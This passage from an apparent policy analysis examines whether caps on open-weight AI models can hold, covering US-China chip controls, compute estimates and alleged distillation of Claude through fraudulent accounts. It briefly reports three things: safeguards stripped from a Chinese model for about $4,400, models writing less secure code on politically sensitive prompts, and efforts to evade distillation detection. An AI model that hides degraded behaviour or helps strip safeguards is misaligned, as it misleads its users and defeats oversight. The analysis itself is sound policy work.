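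An opportunist in Ohio with little money or skill would probably be easier to stop than the criminal group. That person probably relies on Hugging Face for the file and on a cheap American host to run it, and might give up if both refused. MacCarthy's objection to premise 4 is strongest in this case. But the opportunist could still use a smaller model that runs on a home computer, or any foreign host that accepts American customers. Premise 4 therefore holds for organised attackers, especially abroad, but is weaker for amateurs inside cooperating countries.

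### Preventing misuse and reducing dependence

The dispute over a ban intensified in late July. The signatories of Microsoft's open letter of 24 July wrote it while officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, though the letter never mentions China. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and argued that open weights keep customers from being locked into one supplier. Some signatories had a direct interest in the outcome, including DoorDash and SpaceX, which has bought Anysphere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

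Amodei did not sign the letter, but he also opposed a ban. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban also would not help with his larger fear, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it. He wants mandatory safety tests for capable models, and he would also keep advanced chips out of China and act against large-scale distillation. He added that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

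Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. A Just Security article suggests that Anthropic's policy on distillation would remove its Chinese competitors anyway if officials banned their models over unproven accusations. Anthropic does stand to gain from restrictions on its rivals, but Amodei's point about misuse doesn't depend on his motives, and the table supports it. The committees themselves cite an estimate that removing most of the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model cost about $4,400, and a ban on business use would not raise that cost for a criminal.

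Supporters of restrictions have a better case on dependence. The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen fear that companies will come to rely on Chinese models in the same way and then face worse terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

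The comparison holds only in part. The chairmen point out that a renamed model is harder to trace through other companies' products than a radio is to find on a mast. But a model can be much easier to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, and that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. If the developer changes its terms or stops publishing, a company can also keep running the version it has, though it loses the next one.

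Hidden behaviour is another reason to keep Chinese models out of sensitive work. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, but this does not remove such a flaw, and ordinary tests may miss it. A rule against using these models in a power grid or a hospital directly protects the organisation that obeys it, so it can be useful without reaching every copy. A rule against misuse, however, can fail if a single copy reaches someone who intends harm.

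The two aims can also conflict. The committees' first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. To win customers back, American developers would have to publish models about as capable as the Chinese ones, which a ceiling low enough to exclude the Chinese models would forbid.

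## Whether China can train powerful models without American chips

Cooperating countries can do little about a foreign model once organised attackers have its weights. A ceiling therefore holds only if nobody outside the agreement trains and publishes a model above it. Premise 2 of the argument for failure is that at least one country outside the agreement can train such a model. China is the obvious candidate, but its developers need advanced chips, and the United States controls much of the supply.

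In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argues that chip controls can keep China from building more powerful models than the United States. He reasons from the scaling laws that more training compute produces a more capable model, and that China can make only a limited number of the advanced chips that provide this compute, so it could not overtake the United States without American chips. He adds that a chip shortage would also hamper the training of dangerous models that American law cannot reach.

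### Overtaking, matching and passing a ceiling

Amodei's conclusion is about China overtaking the United States, but a ceiling on capability can fail even if China stays behind. To pass the ceiling, China only needs a model more capable than the ceiling allows, however far ahead the best American model is by then.

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed the best closed model, so China had not caught up with the United States. But the 330-point ceiling in the earlier example would already have failed, because Premise 2 is true of any ceiling below the level that Chinese developers have reached. Whether it is true of a higher ceiling depends on when they reach that ceiling.

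A minimum lag is harder to defeat. If American developers must wait five months before publishing a model's weights, a Chinese release undercuts the rule only if it trails the frontier by less than five months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did. If a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers more than five months behind, the American rule could work without China's cooperation.

### What the controls withhold

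The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data fast enough that they don't sit idle. American rules restrict the finished chips, the memory and the machines that print the most advanced dies. They also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, such as those that Nvidia designs in the United States and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

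China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the best chip-printing machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, compensates by putting more silicon into each chip and connecting more chips together. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But Huawei's strongest current chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

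### How large the shortage is

The most quoted figures come from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that he told investors in May that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States and was two years behind as a result, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The paper's source is a document on the code-sharing site GitHub.

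*DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, a news report by Zhang based on minutes of what seems to be the same meeting, gives a different account. Zhang reports that the minutes compare DeepSeek, not China, with the leading American companies. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind and achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the compute. A twentieth is 5%, so the figure for China may be a garbled version of the figure for DeepSeek. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread online.

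Independent estimates also show a large shortage, though a somewhat smaller one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned more than 70%, so Chinese companies had about 7% as much as those five. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where chips have ended up since 2022, and puts 72% in the United States and about 10% in China. By that count, China has about 14% as much compute as the United States.

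China is further behind in new chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's output would do the work of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's the work of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute. Other Chinese companies design chips too, but so do other American ones. Google alone owns chips of its own design equivalent to nearly four million H100s.

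Memory is the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make. By Epoch AI's estimates, about a third of the chips Huawei makes this year use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will run out before the year ends. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

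Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one from Nvidia depends on which chips he meant. On paper, it takes about two Ascend 950s to match Nvidia's H100 and nearly seven to match its newer B300.

Chinese companies are short of chips partly because they have less money, and they could not afford as many as American companies even if the export controls ended. Cheung and Wang cite figures for 2025 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. America's four biggest technology companies put $350 billion or more into AI that year, and the comparable Chinese companies put in under $40 billion between them. AI Signal, a news tracker, reports that the American companies plan to spend $725 billion in 2026 and that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is discussing about $100 billion for 2027.

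### What one laboratory needs

A country's total compute is a poor guide to whether one of its companies can train a particular model. Epoch AI notes that even in the United States, the leading laboratories do not use most of the AI compute. China's supply is smaller and more thinly spread. In a recording translated by The Low Down, which Liang has not confirmed as authentic, he complains that far too many Chinese companies are training their own large models and says he expects only three or four to remain in real competition.

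The minutes that Zhang describes give DeepSeek the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek has used for training. Suppose a training run achieves a fifth of that speed in practice. The 20,000 chips then do 8 × 10^18 operations a second, and the example model from earlier, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, needs:

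(3 × 10^25) / (8 × 10^18) ≈ 3.8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 43 days

At the same speed, training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days. Liang reportedly thinks the largest American models have around 800 billion active parameters, eight times as many as the example model. Training a model that large on the same amount of text would take DeepSeek almost a year and leave no chips for experiments or customers. That fits his reported remark that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size, even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

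A single Chinese company with a modest stock of chips can probably train a model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and, given more time, one above California's higher threshold. But it would struggle to match the largest American training runs. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How Chinese developers get round the shortage

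Fortune (2026) suggests that export controls may have helped companies like DeepSeek by forcing them to make their models much more efficient. For example, using only some of a model's weights for each token cuts the compute for training Kimi K3 to about a twenty-seventh of what it would take with all of them. Such designs help Chinese companies reach a fixed level of capability with fewer chips. But American companies can use the same designs, so Chinese companies can overtake them through efficiency only if the American companies fail to copy it.

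DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. TechInsights' *DeepSeek V4* (2026) judged it comparable to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and noted that it ran on Huawei chips. It is less clear how much of its training was done on Huawei chips. Fortune says DeepSeek used them to train V4 as well as to run it. Before V4 came out, SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. They can train on Chinese chips when they have to, at a higher cost.

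China's production of AI chips is growing but falling further behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* relays a Financial Times report that Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. But half of Huawei's chips this year are a version with slower memory, which it designed for running models rather than training them. They can still help with training indirectly, by taking over work from better chips.

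Smuggling has added a great deal to China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade records give these estimates some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

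Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Until November 2026 this was often legal, because the export rules covered moving chips but not using them remotely. Nobody knows how much they rent, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is about equal to the middle estimate for smuggling, and the upper one would be several times all the compute inside China.

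Singapore's Megaspeed International, the best-known supplier, sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in South-East Asian data centres. American authorities are investigating whether it also sent chips to China illegally. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

### The rule of November 2026

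The Commerce Department announced a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

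The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the sender knows will provide significant computing power to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The nationality of the parent company counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts serving such customers. One that was serving them before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions".

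Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. On the same assumptions as before, 750 H100s would take more than three years to train the example model. The rule adds up data centres that share work over a network, as they must to train one model together, so a company could not avoid the threshold by renting just under it from each of several data centres.

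The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Sales to subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports them.

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips despite the rule. Commerce will consider licence applications case by case, so it may approve some large rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. Someone will have to check that companies using this exemption do not train language models on the chips. The rule controls chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. A bill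 to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House but not the Senate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States thus tightened its control over the chips used to train foreign models but dropped its only export category for model weights.

### Chips that China may buy

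While it was closing off rentals, the American government was allowing some direct chip sales. On 8 December 2025 it announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay because Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. The government later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

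Nvidia has since stopped these sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had ended but gave no reason.

Beijing had already been limiting imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s, half of DeepSeek's reported stock. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could do about two-thirds as much work as everything Huawei will make in 2026. China's shortage is partly Beijing's choice, and Beijing could ease it quickly by letting those chips in.

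### How long a shortage delays a model

How long a shortage of chips holds China back depends on how fast Chinese companies gain compute and how fast better methods reduce the need for it. Suppose an American company has just trained a model, and a Chinese company has only 1/k of the compute that this took. The Chinese company's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of r. The Chinese company catches up with that model after t years, when (g × r)^t = k. Solving for t gives:

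t = ln k / ln(g × r)

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. The table uses that figure for g and two of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress for r.

| Shortage of compute | Growth in Chinese compute | Delay if the need falls 3 times a year | Delay if it falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times a year | 14 months | 9 months |
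| 20 times | 2.5 times a year | 18 months | 11 months |
| 100 times | 2.5 times a year | 27 months | 17 months |
| 20 times | None | 33 months | 16 months |

Increasing the chip shortage from 20-fold to 100-fold adds less than ten months to the delay. Even a company that never got another chip would reach today's frontier in one to three years. Chip controls can therefore delay a Chinese model that passes a fixed ceiling, but they cannot prevent one as long as methods keep improving and spreading to China.

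The delay could be longer than the table suggests. Chinese compute may grow more slowly than the world's, American companies may keep their best methods secret, and better methods may help small training runs less than large ones. But the lags that testers have measured, about two to seven months, are shorter than any in the table. Smuggled and rented chips may give some Chinese companies more compute than estimated, and distillation from American models could also explain some of the difference.

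The same reasoning supports Amodei's claim about overtaking, because American companies' compute is growing too. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate and they use the same methods, the Chinese company reaches each American model's level after the same delay and never gets ahead. To overtake, China would need faster growth in compute or better methods that it kept to itself. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei suggest that China's compute won't grow faster than America's until at least 2030.

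Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China's protected home market and huge production capacity give it a scale that the United States cannot match without its allies. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls gain time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. Amodei could be wrong about the 2030s, but a ceiling near today's frontier would probably fail long before then.

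## How far Chinese models depend on the outputs of American ones

Training on the outputs of American models, known as distillation, may help explain why Chinese developers keep up with American ones better than expected given their shortage of chips. If Chinese developers can exceed a capability ceiling only with a steady supply of outputs from Claude or GPT, American companies could make premise 2 false by cutting off that supply.

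### How distillation works

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the technique to Google researchers in 2015 (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). In a language model, the original form works as follows. A "teacher" model gives every possible next token a probability, and a "student" model learns to reproduce them all. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training reduces

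−Σ p(v) log q(v)

which is lowest when q equals p. Suppose the teacher considers "river" 60% likely, "lake" 30% and "road" 10%. The student learns from this one example that "lake" is a plausible answer and "road" a poor one.

Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it produces, so they have to use the simpler method that Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes and train the student model directly on the teacher's text. The student gets only the word the teacher produced, such as "river", and has to learn the alternatives from other examples.

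To build a language model, developers train a base model on trillions of tokens, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then have it practise tasks through reinforcement learning. Distillation mostly supplies the examples. It cannot replace the practice, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. A teacher model can still help by writing the tasks or grading the attempts.

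The most valuable examples include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which closed developers often hide. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested the effect of removing that reasoning on a small Qwen model that scored 68% on a set of mathematics problems before distillation. The model scored 31% after training on a larger model's answers alone and 68% after training on answers with the reasoning included, so even full distillation did not improve its mathematics. Other students gained more in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), which found that distillation helped in most of its experiments and that a much stronger teacher tended to help more than a slightly stronger one.

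Training on the teacher's answers costs very little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. For the earlier example model, with 100 billion active parameters, that would take

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

or less than a hundredth of one percent of the compute for the whole model. The developer also avoids much of the trial and error of finding out how to produce good examples. But it still has to train the base model, which is why Toner says distillation cannot steal a model outright.

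Some abilities survive distillation better than others. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller Qwen models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97%. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it scored 34% against R1's 72%. Guessing would score about 25%. Distilled models also tend to be weak at recalling facts. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher on one measure and still lack abilities outside that measure. Benchmark scores may make a distilled model look closer to its teacher than it is.

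### When distillation breaks a rule

Much distillation is routine. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distill commercial models for research. American companies also train their models on data from Chinese ones. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as it was free to do.

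OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. A company that does so breaks a contract, but not necessarily a criminal or export law. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

The campaigns alleged in 2026 also involved deception. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies it accuses would have needed false accounts or middlemen to reach it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the White House defended ordinary distillation and open weights but condemned covert copying.

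### The allegations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic said that metadata from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

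Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, and that they mainly targeted its skill at software engineering and long tasks.

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to estimate how much text Moonshot and MiniMax had collected. The same assumption gives a rough figure for each of the four companies:

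| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks that DeepSeek collected too little to matter, but that MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to meaningfully improve a model.

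On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and using it on Anthropic's Fable model (Quartz, 2026). CyberScoop reported that he did not explain how the government knew.

The dates make the strongest form of the claim about Fable hard to accept. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia left out Fable's first release, from 9 to 12 June, but even counting that, Fable was publicly available for only about 18 days before K3's launch. That is long enough for a late round of fine-tuning but much too short to train a base model of K3's size, which would take about six weeks on the chips DeepSeek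 reportedly has.

Lambert's later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also concludes that Fable probably had no effect on K3. Earlier Claude models could have affected it, given the exchanges Anthropic had already reported. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged K3 "somewhat distilled".

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accuse these companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The advisory lists the models each company allegedly targeted, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus for Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names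 six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. On Beijing's role, the agencies say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The two House committees that investigated Chinese models took much the same view in November. They concluded in their report, which is on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

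### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations against Moonshot on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the United States had no evidence and had ignored how soon Chinese models came out after American ones. The timing is a good argument against the claim about Fable but a weak one against the general charge, because a company that distills can also release models soon after its American competitors.

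The day after the joint advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, and accused the United States of a double standard because American companies distill Chinese models. At least one American company has done so, as Inkling shows. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to build on, while Anthropic's terms forbid the equivalent use of Claude. The ministry considers some of those terms unfair, especially the ban on customers in whole countries. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

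### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic has the account records and the Chinese companies have the training data, but neither side has published enough for an outsider to check the accusations. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The joint advisory adds the authority of three agencies that can see intelligence the public cannot. But *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers objected to the lack of public evidence in Moonshot's case.

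Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on text that Claude wrote. This suggests that their training data included Claude's outputs, but it does not show how many there were or how much they helped. Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. She added that public information did not show how much distillation helped, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason the companies kept up.

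### Defences and legislation

Developers of closed models look for unusual patterns of requests, verify accounts more strictly and share warnings. They can also hide a model's reasoning or make its outputs less useful for training. The joint advisory suggests quietly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, though The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers. These measures make distillation harder but do not end it. Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the military, have published work on how to avoid detection, according to the Jamestown Foundation. According to Lawfare, Chinese laboratories are likely to put great effort into overcoming whatever Washington does.

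A US House committee approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, a week after its introduction. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft that would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctions against them. Sanctions could deter companies that want American customers or chips, but would do less to deter those that already have neither.

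### How much distillation contributes

Epoch AI guesses from a handful of cases that distillation lets a company approach the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. One of those cases is Olmo 3, which beat comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most part of that saving.

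The formula for the effect of a chip shortage can turn such a guess into months. If distillation reduces the compute a company needs by a factor of s, losing it makes the company's shortage s times as large. With compute growing by a factor of g a year and the need for it falling by a factor of r, the added delay in years is

ln s / ln(g × r)

The size of the original shortage drops out. The table uses the same growth in Chinese compute as before, 2.5 times a year.

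| Compute saved by distillation | Added delay if the need falls 3 times a year | Added delay if it falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.4 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 times | 6.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 5 times | 9.6 months | 6.0 months |

Lambert's view would put the saving near the top of the table. He argues that distillation matters less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that turning copied examples into a strong model takes a lot of further work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distillation as an efficient way to start a model reasoning, and denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress.

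Companies' financial accounts have not settled how far Chinese models depend on the outputs of American ones. A company that learns from others should need fewer experiments of its own and use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. Epoch AI compared companies' spending and found that MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not.

### Whether closed developers control the lag

Kratsios argued in April that the distilled abilities some companies build on may not last as American defences improve (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). If Chinese developers depend on American outputs, they cannot start copying a new ability until they can use a model that has it. An American company could then delay them by releasing the model later or only to trusted customers, and Chinese developers would struggle to take the lead.

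A model trained on another model's outputs can sometimes surpass it, however. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. A Chinese company could likewise catch up through distillation and then pull ahead through its own reinforcement learning, although American companies could be improving their models in the same way.

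Hacking ability is a partial test of dependence, because closed models often refuse to demonstrate hacking and so provide fewer outputs to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is much weaker at hacking than at general tasks because Moonshot could not collect Claude's best hacking outputs. That gap is consistent with dependence, but also with the simpler explanation that Moonshot had not trained K3 much for hacking.

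GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese developers can make large gains without the outputs of American models. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on ExploitBench in about two months, without a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training can include training on another model's outputs, but Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, which does not require them.

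If Chinese models depended heavily on American outputs, they should trail by much longer in hacking than in general ability. But the measured lags are similar, at four to six months on Epoch AI's general index in early 2026 and four to seven months on hacking in the British tests. This evidence against heavy dependence is weak because closed models freely answer programming questions, and programming skill carries over to hacking.

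A developer could distinguish between the two readings by training two copies of one base model with the same compute, giving American outputs to only one, and comparing them on private tests. If the copy without American outputs fell six months behind the other across most subjects, that would mean Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation. A difference of a few weeks would mean that closed developers have little control over it. The companies best placed to run this experiment have little reason to publish the result.

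The closest real case is Mythos Preview, which Z.ai could not buy access to. Only five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview did. Withholding Mythos Preview did not prevent this, but Z.ai may have learned from other strong American models that were on sale in the meantime.

The supply of American outputs would also be hard to cut off. A company that restricts access to its models achieves little while its rivals sell comparable ones, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling access to developers. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so Chinese companies may be able to train on the outputs of their own open models instead of those of Claude or GPT. Interconnected expects the end of distillation to be a temporary setback, worst for small independent laboratories and milder for companies such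 as ByteDance that have plenty of their own data.

After a temporary setback, Chinese developers would still pass a fixed capability ceiling a few months later, but the setback could preserve a minimum lag behind closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind, too soon for the five-month rule in the earlier example. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, losing it would have added at least four months, putting Moonshot more than six months behind. If it cuts compute by only a factor of 1.5, Moonshot would still have been less than five months behind.

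## Whether China will go on allowing publication

Chips and distillation affect how strong a model a Chinese company can train, but a ceiling on open models fails only when somebody publishes the weights of a model above it. Premise 3 of the argument for failure is that developers outside the agreement will publish such models. In China, a company has to want to publish its weights and the government has to let it. Chinese companies have often decided against publishing, but the government is not known to have blocked a release.

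### What Beijing gains from open weights

Influence abroad is one reason for Beijing to allow publication. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative to help developing countries use AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank Beijing set up for Asia a decade ago, with models instead of loans. Many countries already use Chinese models. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its own models on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

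Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Once a developer publishes a model, Huawei or any of its rivals can adapt chips and software to run it well. This weakens one of Nvidia's main advantages, which is that most AI developers write their programs for its CUDA software. Chinese companies short of chips also benefit when developers elsewhere improve the published models at their own expense.

Chinese scholars also argue that open weights make users independent of suppliers. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can switch it off, as Anthropic had to do to its customers in June. But a Chinese ministry could get the same independence from a private copy, so this is a much weaker reason for developers to post weights on Hugging Face than to share them within China.

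Foreigners can also use what Chinese companies publish to compete with them, as Cursor did when it built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, defends export controls partly on the grounds that they keep others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. The more familiar reason to restrict publication is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is published. An engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing changes little for now, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models.

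### Which risks might change Beijing's mind

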